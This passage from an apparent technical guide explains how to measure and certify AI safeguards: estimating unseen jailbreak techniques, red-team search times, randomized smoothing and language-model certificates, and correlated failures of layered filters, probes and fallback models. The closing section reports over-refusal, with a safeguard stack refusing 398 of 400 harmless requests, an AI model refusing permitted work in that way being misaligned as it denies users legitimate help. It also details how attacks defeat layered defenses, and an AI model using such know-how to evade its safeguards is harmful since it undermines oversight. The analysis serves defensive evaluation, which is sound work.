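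Suppose a red team sorts 200 successful attacks into 25 techniques, of which ten appeared once and five appeared twice. The chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is about 10/200, or 5%. The Chao estimator gives a lower bound on the number of techniques not yet seen, *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>), where *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of techniques that appeared once and twice. In this example, the lower bound is ten. The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts how many new techniques a longer search would find. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), it performs well up to a doubling of the sample and can become unstable beyond that.

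These methods need a rule for deciding when two attacks belong to the same species. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimates to conditions that a deployed model has rarely or never encountered, treats defining that rule as a key step. *AutoPI* notes that there is no agreed rule for prompt injection. If testers group attacks by shared words, they count paraphrases of one trick as separate species and the estimate comes out too high. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes this effect in another setting. If testers group attacks too broadly, they may count a new kind of attack as one they have already seen.

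A harder problem is that attackers do not choose techniques at random. A tool that keeps using one trick will produce thousands of copies of it and almost no technique that appears only once. The Good-Turing estimate will then be close to zero, which correctly predicts that the tool will find little more if it continues the same way. It does not predict what an attacker with different habits would find, so a low estimate is reassuring only if the attackers were varied.

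Comparing the findings of independent teams can help estimate how many techniques exist. Suppose one team finds 20 techniques, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first team has found a third of the second team's techniques. If it has also found about a third of all techniques, the total is about 60 (20 × 15/5), of which the two teams have found 30. When both teams start with the same easy techniques, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate is too low, so it works best as a rough minimum.

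### Hours instead of attempts

Counting attempts makes little sense when one attempt takes five seconds and another takes a week to prepare. For universal jailbreaks, developers often report how long skilled people searched before finding one. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it expected the model's safeguards against hacking requests to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

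Part of the evidence came from a bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan. The public competition targeted Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to those of Fable 5. By June 5, 2026, participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks and two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks in the set. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

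The rule of three also works for time. If breaks occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>, which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak therefore gives 95% confidence that finding one takes at least about 333 hours on average. The two task-specific jailbreaks found in 1,000 hours are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 140 hours to one every 4,100 hours.

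This calculation treats all hours as interchangeable, which makes the defense look stronger. If a universal jailbreak takes one expert 40 hours of cumulative work, 500 people who each try for two hours will never find it. The bounty averaged an attempt every 36 seconds, so many of its hours may have gone to quick tries. Participants also could not automate attacks through an API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them.

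Skilled testers with more freedom got further. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the final version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, it found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After roughly two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete whole tasks. AISI warned that these times do not measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because testing time was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

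AISI's few hours and the bounty's 1,000 hours are compatible because the goals were different. A report of search time must therefore specify exactly what ended the search. It must also account for searches that ended without a break. Suppose five teams attack a system. Two succeed, after 10 and 30 hours, and three give up after 20, 40 and 40 hours. Averaging only the successful searches gives 20 hours, which is far too short because it leaves out the 100 hours the other three teams spent without finding a break.

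Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They solve it with survival analysis, which in this case counts each unfinished search for as long as it lasted. After ten hours, four of the five teams had not found a break, so the estimated chance that the system survives ten hours is 80%. By 30 hours, one team had quit and one of the three still searching had found a break, so the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. If the break rate were constant, two breaks in 140 total hours of searching would mean one every 70 hours on average. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies this approach to agents, but counts attack strategies tried instead of hours. It summarizes the results by the area under the curve of jailbreaks found, which distinguishes two systems with the same final success rate if one broke much sooner.

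Survival analysis assumes that the teams that stopped would have been as likely to break the system as those that continued. Teams often stop because they are making no progress, and this makes the system look easier to break than it is. Anthropic switched its private competition to hourly pay because the task was so hard that participants might have lost interest.

The hours are often estimates as well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how researchers estimated the hours spent on an earlier red-teaming program. They divided time into blocks and counted the blocks in which a participant sent requests. They chose the block length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, but those reported hours may have been too high, and heavy traffic in a block may have come from a script. This uncertainty carries over into any risk model that uses search times, like the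 one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025).

### What a report of a success rate must contain

A reader can make use of a published ASR only if the report also includes:

- The exact system, with its safeguards, settings and any fallback model. Gray Swan discovered that runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier tests of Claude models had in fact used step-by-step reasoning, because a default setting had changed.
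- The attacker's access, feedback, number of tries and rule for stopping, along with results at several budgets if possible. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many tries each had and how one of them searched.
- The definition of success, and the judge's error rates for each target and type of attack. If the attacker used the same judge to choose its attacks, the report should say so, because the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.
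- The number of successes and attempts in each scenario, with an interval that allows for clustering.
- How the testers chose the scenarios and attacks, and how many distinct techniques remain after merging copies.
- The result of sending the unmodified request the same number of times, if the test concerns jailbreaks.
- The length of every search, including those that found nothing, if the measure is effort.

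A short statement of the results of Fable 5.1's computer-use test might read: "An automated attacker trained on the 14 test scenarios made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded once in each of two scenarios (14% of scenarios, with a 95% interval of 2% to 43%). The model used step-by-step reasoning and had no detector for injected text. One of the two successes came through the older model that answers flagged requests."

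## What probabilistic verification can and cannot guarantee

Red-team results describe the attacks that somebody tried. Verification aims for more: a mathematical proof about a whole set of inputs, including those that nobody has tested. Probability can enter such a proof in different places, and "99.9% safe" could refer to any of these claims:

- A worst-case claim states that no input in a set *S* causes a failure.
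- A distributional claim states that an input drawn at random from a distribution *D* causes a failure with probability below ε.
- A certificate comes from a procedure that examines one input at a time and declares a region around it safe. The procedure errs with probability at most α.

Suppose a filter reads messages of eight lowercase letters and fails on exactly one of them. There are 26<sup>8</sup> such messages, or about 209 billion, so a random message gets through about once in 209 billion tries. The distributional claim that the filter rarely fails on random messages is therefore very strong, but the worst-case claim that it never fails is false, and an attacker who learns the one bad message gets through every time.

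### Randomized smoothing

Certificates of this kind became practical for large neural networks with randomized smoothing, a defense for image classifiers. Earlier researchers had proposed the method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest guarantee it can give. For a single image, the procedure is:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
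2. Have an ordinary network classify each copy, and count the votes.
3. Use the votes to calculate a lower bound *p* on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class (a one-sided version of the binomial interval in the previous section).
4. If *p* is above one half, certify that every image within a distance of σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) gets the same class.

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 covers an attack that changes 1,000 pixel values by about nine levels out of 255 each.

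The proof works because an attacker who changes the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier, among all those consistent with *p*, would lose the most votes from a shift of size *r*. Its share of votes for the original class falls to

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *r*/σ)

In the example, that share is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16, where the class could change. The proof covers the worst possible classifier, so it holds for any network and doesn't require understanding how the network works.

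The error rate α covers only the noise in step 1. An unlucky draw could make *p* look higher than it is, which would make the certified radius too large. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001 and drew 100,000 noisy copies per image. If the bound on *p* is correct, every image inside the radius has the same most likely class under noise, so even an adaptive attacker who knows the network and the defense cannot find an exception there. The expected number of wrong certificates grows with the number of certificates issued, not with the number of attacks, and 1,000 certificates contain at most one wrong one on average.

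A deployed classifier is slightly weaker than the one in the proof because it has to estimate the most likely class from a limited number of votes. It abstains when the vote is close, and otherwise returns the wrong class with probability at most α. An attacker can move an image to just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly even, and make the classifier abstain most of the time. If α is 0.001 and every query draws fresh noise, 1,000 such queries could also have up to a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. A defender can avoid both problems by certifying a smaller radius, within which the right class keeps a clear lead.

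The guarantee covers fewer images as the radius grows, and it takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Each certificate took 110 seconds. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. The guarantee covers only changes within a ball of the certified radius, because for any larger change some classifier with the same vote probabilities would fail. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixel values and move it outside the ball, though a person would hardly notice.

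### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some researchers estimate how often a network fails on random inputs instead of certifying regions. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion random tests. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used a cheaper method called multi-level splitting. It needs a score *s* that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, with a failure at zero or above. For rising levels *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to zero,

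P(*s* ≥ 0) = P(*s* ≥ *L*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*s* ≥ *L*<sub>2</sub> given *s* ≥ *L*<sub>1</sub>) × …

A failure rate of one in ten billion can be estimated as the product of ten factors, each about a tenth. The program draws random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest to failing, and copies them. It then makes small random changes to the copies, without letting them fall below the current level of closeness to failure, and repeats.

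Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Testing ten billion random inputs per property missed the failures for eight of the 172, while splitting found an example for every one, typically in about three seconds instead of three minutes. An example proves that a failure exists, but finding none shows only that failures are probably rarer than a cutoff the tester chose.

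### When the attacker chooses the input

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues trained image classifiers to withstand most small changes instead of all of them, because training against the worst change usually lowers accuracy. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, when each pixel value could change by at most eight levels out of 255.

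| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Images that withstand at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy when an attacker picks the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Against changes an attacker picks | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Against most random changes | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The classifier that did best against random changes did worst against an attacker. For most images, less than 1% of the possible changes are harmful, so random draws rarely include one, but the attack uses the network's gradients to find them. If the changes come from a dirty lens, the method of Robey and colleagues looks like the better choice. Webb and colleagues also warn that their estimates may not suit a system with an effective adversary, because inputs that cause failures can exist yet have zero probability under the chosen distribution.

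A distributional claim still limits the failure rate against a limited attacker. If the attacker can make no input more than *c* times as likely as it is under *D*, the failure rate is at most *c* × ε. With ε at one in a million and *c* at 100, that is one in 10,000. But an attacker who can send any exact message can raise that message's probability to 1. If the message causes a failure, *c* × ε is then at least 1, so the bound does not rule out any failure rate.

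Whether a probabilistic guarantee holds against an attacker depends on who draws the random value. In smoothing, the defender draws the noise, just as they would draw an encryption key, and the attacker cannot influence it. When a developer tests a model on a sample of ordinary prompts, the randomness comes from the users, and an attacker can write a prompt that none of them would write.

### Model checking with an attacker in the model

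Many attacks take several steps, and the attacker can base each one on the result of the last. Probabilistic model checking calculates the best an attacker can do in such a system. The analyst describes the system as a Markov decision process, which lists its possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. According to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, security analysts naturally let the adversary choose the actions and use the probabilities for everything that depends on chance. If *V*(*s*) is the attacker's best chance of eventually reaching a bad state from state *s*, then *V* is 1 in the bad states, and elsewhere

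*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)

A program such as PRISM solves these equations for all states together, so the answer covers every sequence of listed actions, including those no red team would think of.

Steel's *PIN Cracking Schemes* applied this to the tamper-proof devices that process encrypted PINs for banks. The devices never reveal a PIN, but a corrupt employee can send them altered requests, and whether a device reports an error depends on the PIN's digits. The published fragment of Steel's model has three requests for one digit, which test whether it is 8 or 9, whether it is from 2 to 7, and whether it is 2, 3, 8 or 9.

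Suppose the employee can send two requests and wants to narrow the digit to a pair, such as 0 and 1. If the employee starts with the request that singles out 8 and 9, they succeed 40% of the time. Starting with the one that singles out 2 to 7 raises this to 60%, the highest rate possible.

Both figures assume that all ten digits are equally common. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 each appeared 15% of the time and the other six were equally common, the best strategy would succeed 73% of the time. The digits in real PINs have been uneven in this way. *Probability Theory for Pickpockets* estimated that a thief had a 28% chance of guessing the first digit of a bank card's PIN and a 20% chance of guessing each of the others, whereas with well-generated PINs the chances would have been 11% and 10%. Multiplying the chances for each digit gives odds of about 1 in 430 of guessing the whole PIN, instead of 1 in 9,000.

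A model's list of attacker actions can also be wrong. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) describes an attack that lets a bank employee find a PIN in 15 guesses on average, where the designers had intended 5,000. A model in which the employee could only guess whole PINs would have returned 5,000 with no error in its arithmetic.

For a system that contains a language model, the analyst would have to enter a measured attack success rate as one of the probabilities. That rate can rise greatly when the attacker improves, as it did in the coding tests of Claude Opus 5, and a model checker would still accept the outdated figure. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models that allow for uncertain probabilities, but a range helps only if it covers the success rates of attackers that nobody has built yet.

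Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, model network defense without probabilities, as a game in which the attacker may make any move within stated limits. Their analysis either finds a defense that always works or proves that none exists. They also prove that tightening the limits on the attacker can never make a system harder to defend, so a certificate is easier to get when the analyst assumes a weak attacker. A certificate may also leave out much of what an operator cares about. All five networks they tested had a certified defense, but under adaptive attack, two with nearly identical structural scores kept an average of 22.7% and 80.7% of their machines clean.

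Researchers have begun to check language models in similar ways. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) represents text generation as a Markov chain in PRISM. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) checks models that choose each action from the current state alone. This method does not cover most prompt injection, because an agent that has read a malicious email acts on all the text it has seen, and there are far too many possible texts to list as states. *ProbGuard* (2025) also models an agent's behavior as probabilistic transitions between states, but uses them to predict safety violations while the agent runs.

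### Certificates for language models

SmoothLLM adapts smoothing to jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. It randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. The original guarantee, given in full in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes the added string is "*k*-unstable", meaning it always fails once at least *k* of its characters change.

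Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks worked less often as the number of changed characters, *k*, increased, but the success rate did not drop to zero. On Llama 2, one fitted curve was 0.292 × e<sup>−0.376*k*</sup> + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after *k* or more changes. In their example, with *k* at 6, ε at 5% and ten copies of each prompt, the defense succeeds at least 95% of the time.

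The weak point is ε, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate as an average over many attacks, although the theorem requires it to hold for the particular string the attacker sends. If 5% of strings survived every random change and the rest survived none, the average would be 5%, but voting would never stop the strings that survived. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the random changes, and such attackers would look for those strings.

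Another approach assumes that the attacker can change only a limited number of tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that makes many copies of the prompt, randomly removes parts of each, and relies on the model's answers to them. On Llama 3, this cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result for known attacks and is separate from the certificate, which holds only for prompts within a provable number of changed tokens.

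The guarantee is useful only if the attacker can change just a few tokens. Consider a defense that takes a vote over many copies of a 100-token input, each keeping 20 tokens at random. If the attacker changes three tokens, 51% of the copies contain none of them, so about half the votes cannot be affected. If the attacker changes 50, only about one copy in 11 million contains none of them.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtained a bound that holds for every possible prompt by limiting the output instead. Their method, VALID, suits a chatbot with a narrow subject. The main model *L* proposes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. A small guide model *G*, trained only on the permitted subject, calculates how likely *y* is without seeing the prompt. The system accepts the answer only if *L* does not find it too much more likely than *G* does,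 and after *T* rejections it declines to answer. The probability of giving any particular answer is then at most

2<sup>*kN*</sup> × *T* × *G*(*y*)

where *N* is the answer's length in tokens and *k* sets how strict the test is. The prompt does not appear in this formula, so no wording of the prompt can raise the bound. Emde and colleagues give the example of a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, which requires a bound of about one in a billion.

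The bound applies to each forbidden answer separately, so a billion wordings of the same forbidden advice, each with a bound of one in a billion, could together have a probability of 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all forbidden answers, so they certify a finite sample of them. The guide also has to assign a low probability to forbidden answers, which is easier when a user asks a medical chatbot for help with tax fraud than when the user asks about poisons. A general assistant has no narrow subject on which to train a guide.

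Other work bounds the risk of one fixed prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that plain sampling does this badly, because harmful answers are so rare that the lower bound on their probability is usually zero. In *BEAVER* (2025), Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues instead build a tree of possible answers, token by token, always extending the most likely unfinished branch. Suppose the finished branches contain safe answers with a total probability of 90% and violations with a total of 2%. The remaining 8% could turn out safe or violating, so the true probability of a violation is between 2% and 10%, with no sampling error.

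Wadhwa and colleagues then draw prompts at random from a distribution and use these bounds to estimate how many are risky. Across three tasks (privacy, insecure code and toxic language) and five open-weight models, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky. The bounds for each prompt are exact, but the estimate covers only the distribution the prompts were drawn from, and an attacker can choose a prompt from outside it.

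Guarantees for single answers also weaken over a conversation. If each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever happened before, multiplying gives a lower bound of about 61% on the chance that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups turns into types of conversation and reports a lower bound about twice as high as multiplication gives for the cases it studies.

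### Why paraphrase and persuasion escape the proofs

For photographs, a small ball is a reasonable stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but text has no such stand-in. Deleting "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning, while translating the instruction changes every word and keeps the meaning. Researchers can convert sentences into points in a space where similar meanings tend to be close together, but a proof about a ball in that space does not show that every paraphrase lies inside it.

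Persuasion is even harder to certify against, because the attacker need not start from a prompt that the model refused. If someone invents a job, a reason or a series of innocent-looking questions, there is no original prompt for a certified region to surround. Certifying the attacker's own prompt does not help either, because smoothing only shows that similar prompts get the same verdict. If a filter wrongly accepts a persuasive prompt, the certificate shows only that the filter accepts similar prompts too.

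A developer can prove a worst-case claim about a small set of inputs, but an attacker can use inputs outside that set. If the developer enlarged the set to include all possible text, a single known jailbreak would make the claim false.

"Harmful" is as hard to define as "similar". Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so their bounds cover only what the program judging the answers counts as harmful. Rules for agents are also hard to specify formally. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that on one benchmark, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. If a rule is mistranslated, even a valid proof based on it may provide no protection.

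Proofs are more useful when a designer can limit what the attacker may send (a later section covers rules that ordinary code enforces outside the model). For example, a field that accepts only a date from the past hundred years has about 36,500 possible values. If the rest of the prompt is fixed and the model always picks the most likely token, a developer can test every value and make a worst-case claim that doesn't rely on probability.

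## Combining several imperfect defenses

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. An agent may have a model trained to refuse harmful requests, a classifier that screens incoming text and a check on each action before it runs, so an attack has to get past every layer. If layer *i* misses a share *p*<sub>*i*</sub> of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all *n* layers is

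*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

This product rule makes layering look extremely effective. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten protections that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion cases. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, assumes that four layers around a government chatbot miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% of attacks, and multiplies these rates to get a combined miss rate of 0.045%.

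Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Without that assumption, we can be sure only that the layers together miss no more attacks than the best layer does alone. In Patil's example, the best layer is human review, which misses 5% of attacks, about 110 times the product of the miss rates. Patil also estimates a combined miss rate of 8.2% if failures are highly correlated, but that is impossible under Patil's own assumptions, because human review alone would miss fewer.

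### Why separately built defenses fail together

Designers of critical software once hoped to get independent failures by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some inputs are harder than others, such programs tend to fail together even when the teams never communicate.

The argument carries over to filters. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a filter built in a certain way misses attack *x*. Two filters built separately in that way both miss it with probability θ(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over all attacks, the joint miss rate is

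mean of θ<sup>2</sup> = (mean of θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ

The product rule gives only the first term on the right. The variance is zero if every attack is equally hard to catch, and otherwise it raises the joint miss rate. Suppose 10% of attacks are of a hard kind that a filter misses 91% of the time, and it misses 1% of the rest.

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | One filter misses | Two filters both miss |
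|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

Each filter misses 10% of attacks, so by the product rule two filters should miss 1%, but they miss 8.3%. Ten such filters would miss 3.9%, rather than the one in ten billion expected from the same rule. An attacker who sends only attacks that are hard for the filters to catch gets past two filters 83% of the time and past ten 39% of the time.

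An attack that has passed one filter will probably pass another, so unequal odds of success help the attacker when defenses are layered. In the earlier calculations of repeated attempts, they helped the defender, because a target that had resisted one attempt would probably resist the next.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. People at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simulated missile-launch decision, and each program was run on a million test inputs. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and describes two recent studies that found the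 same pattern in code written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents running 23 models write 48 programs from the original specification. Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models, and found that a majority vote among five programs produced less than half the improvement expected from independent failures.

### Common causes

Layers can also share a specific cause of failure. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a typical example is a power cut that stops both a pump and its backup. The standard way to model it uses a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its twin. If each component fails with probability *p*, both fail with probability of about

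β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]<sup>2</sup>

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%, both pumps fail in about 1 in 10,000 cases, whereas the product rule gives 1 in a million. A third pump would add little, because the shared cause would stop it too.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, applies the same idea to AI safeguards. If an event that can defeat every layer occurs with probability γ, and the layers otherwise fail independently with probabilities of at most ε<sub>1</sub>, ε<sub>2</sub> and so on, the joint miss rate is at most

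γ + (1 − γ) × ε<sub>1</sub> × ε<sub>2</sub> × …

If γ is one in 100, a developer cannot show a miss rate below one in 1,000, however good the individual layers become. Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, content policies and infrastructure as possible common causes but does not measure γ. Patil assumes that β is at most 15%, based on how many attack types in a list of eight would work regardless of how a layer detects attacks.

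The beta factor was designed for faults that happen at random. An attacker who finds a weakness the defenses share can use it every time, so a β of 10%, even if correct for a broad mix of attacks, may be of little use for estimating that attacker's chances.

### Measurements on AI guardrails

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) says a key unanswered question is whether the layers around an agent fail independently enough to provide real assurance. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this with 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which the defenses should have blocked. The defenses were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges.

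| Pair | Each misses | Both miss if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Fitting the beta-factor formula to the two judges gives a β of about 46%, three times the limit Patil assumes. Yang expresses the same result as the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. Pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference, since an OpenAI judge paired with a DeepSeek judge was equivalent to only 1.4 layers.

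A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

Yang did not test against an adaptive attacker, and notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection on subjects they were not written for. On another team's collection of risky code, every layer missed most cases, and the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between fully overlapping and independent.

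*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) did use adaptive attackers. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model, and attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests. Apart from the strongest one, a classifier called a guard model, the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. On Vicuna-7B, most of this overlap came from differences between the requests. Accounting for how easily each request broke the unprotected model removed 71% of the overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument would suggest, but only 34% on Llama 2, which refuses far more readily.

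Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the combined system. The six weaker safeguards together let through 57% of requests, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The predicted figure was 47%, the share of requests that had got past all six in separate tests. They conclude that such predictions overstate how well combined safeguards work, but chance in the search for successful attacks may explain much of the gap. By their figures, two separate runs against the unprotected model would each succeed on 74% of requests, but only about 67% of requests would succeed in both runs.

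The guard model let through 3% of attacks on its own and 2% with the six weaker safeguards added, which is not a measurable difference. But a second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model on 19% of requests. A stack that depends on one strong layer therefore protects against a new kind of attack only as well as that layer does.

### Probes and the fallback model

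Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 show how much an added layer can help. The company uses detectors called probes to inspect the results of an agent's tool calls, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Gray Swan ran the coding tests described earlier, with its older and newer attackers, both with and without the probes. Anthropic reports these results for models with step-by-step reasoning turned on:

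| Model and attacker | Attempts that succeed, no probes | With probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, older | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, newer | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, newer | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, newer | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters with both attackers. But they did little to stop a persistent version of the newer attacker, which still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. They also helped Sonnet 5 much less than the other models. This may be because Sonnet 5 already resists the attacks that the probes catch most easily, so the attacks that work on it tend to be hard for the probes to catch too.

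The same tests showed that one safeguard can weaken another. In the test with the older attacker, the classifier meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking sent 95% of requests to the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, probably because coding tasks with an attack in them resemble hacking. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the newer attacker, all the successful attacks were again on requests handled by Opus 4.8, which implies that roughly 89% of the attacks it received succeeded.

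In a browser test without probes, sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, but these attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of attempts with a fallback and 0.9% of those without one. The two rates are not fully comparable, because the classifier determined which requests went to Opus 4.8 and may have sent it the more dangerous ones. On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from public contests, the fallback did not visibly raise the success rate, with attacks succeeding in one of 1,653 runs with it and four of 5,471 without it.

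The product rule omits this effect because it includes only two outcomes for each layer, blocking an attack or letting it through. Here, a layer that worked as designed against misuse changed which model received the prompt injection. A developer could avoid this by refusing flagged requests outright, which would annoy more legitimate users, or by falling back only to a model that resists injection as well as the original does. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

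### The price in false alarms

Every layer that can block an attack can also block a legitimate user. When attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a share *b* of messages are attacks, and a filter flags a share *d* of attacks and *f* of harmless messages, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Stefan Axelsson applied this calculation to network intrusion detection in 1999. In his example, a system logs a million records a day, and about 20 of them come from an intrusion. A detector that catches all 20 but flags one harmless record in 100,000 raises ten false alarms, so only two thirds of its alarms are real. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would raise 10,000 false alarms for the same 20 real ones.

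The mail agent from the earlier example reads 500,000 messages a day. Suppose that 50 are attacks, and that its filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless messages. It flags 45 attacks and about 5,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 11,000 harmless messages.

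The effect of a second filter depends on how the company combines the two. If either filter can block a message, fewer attacks get through, but the number of false alarms can double to 10,000 a day. If both must flag a message to block it, and they err independently, false alarms fall to about 50 a day and the filters catch about 40 of the 50 attacks. But harmless messages also vary in how hard they are to classify. A security newsletter that quotes a prompt injection will probably trip both filters, so the real number of false alarms would be higher than 50.

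Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how false alarms add up across seven safeguards, using 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. On a larger set of harmless but sensitive-looking requests, the stack refused 398 of 400. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but a stack this strict would be useless to anyone whose work involves sensitive subjects.

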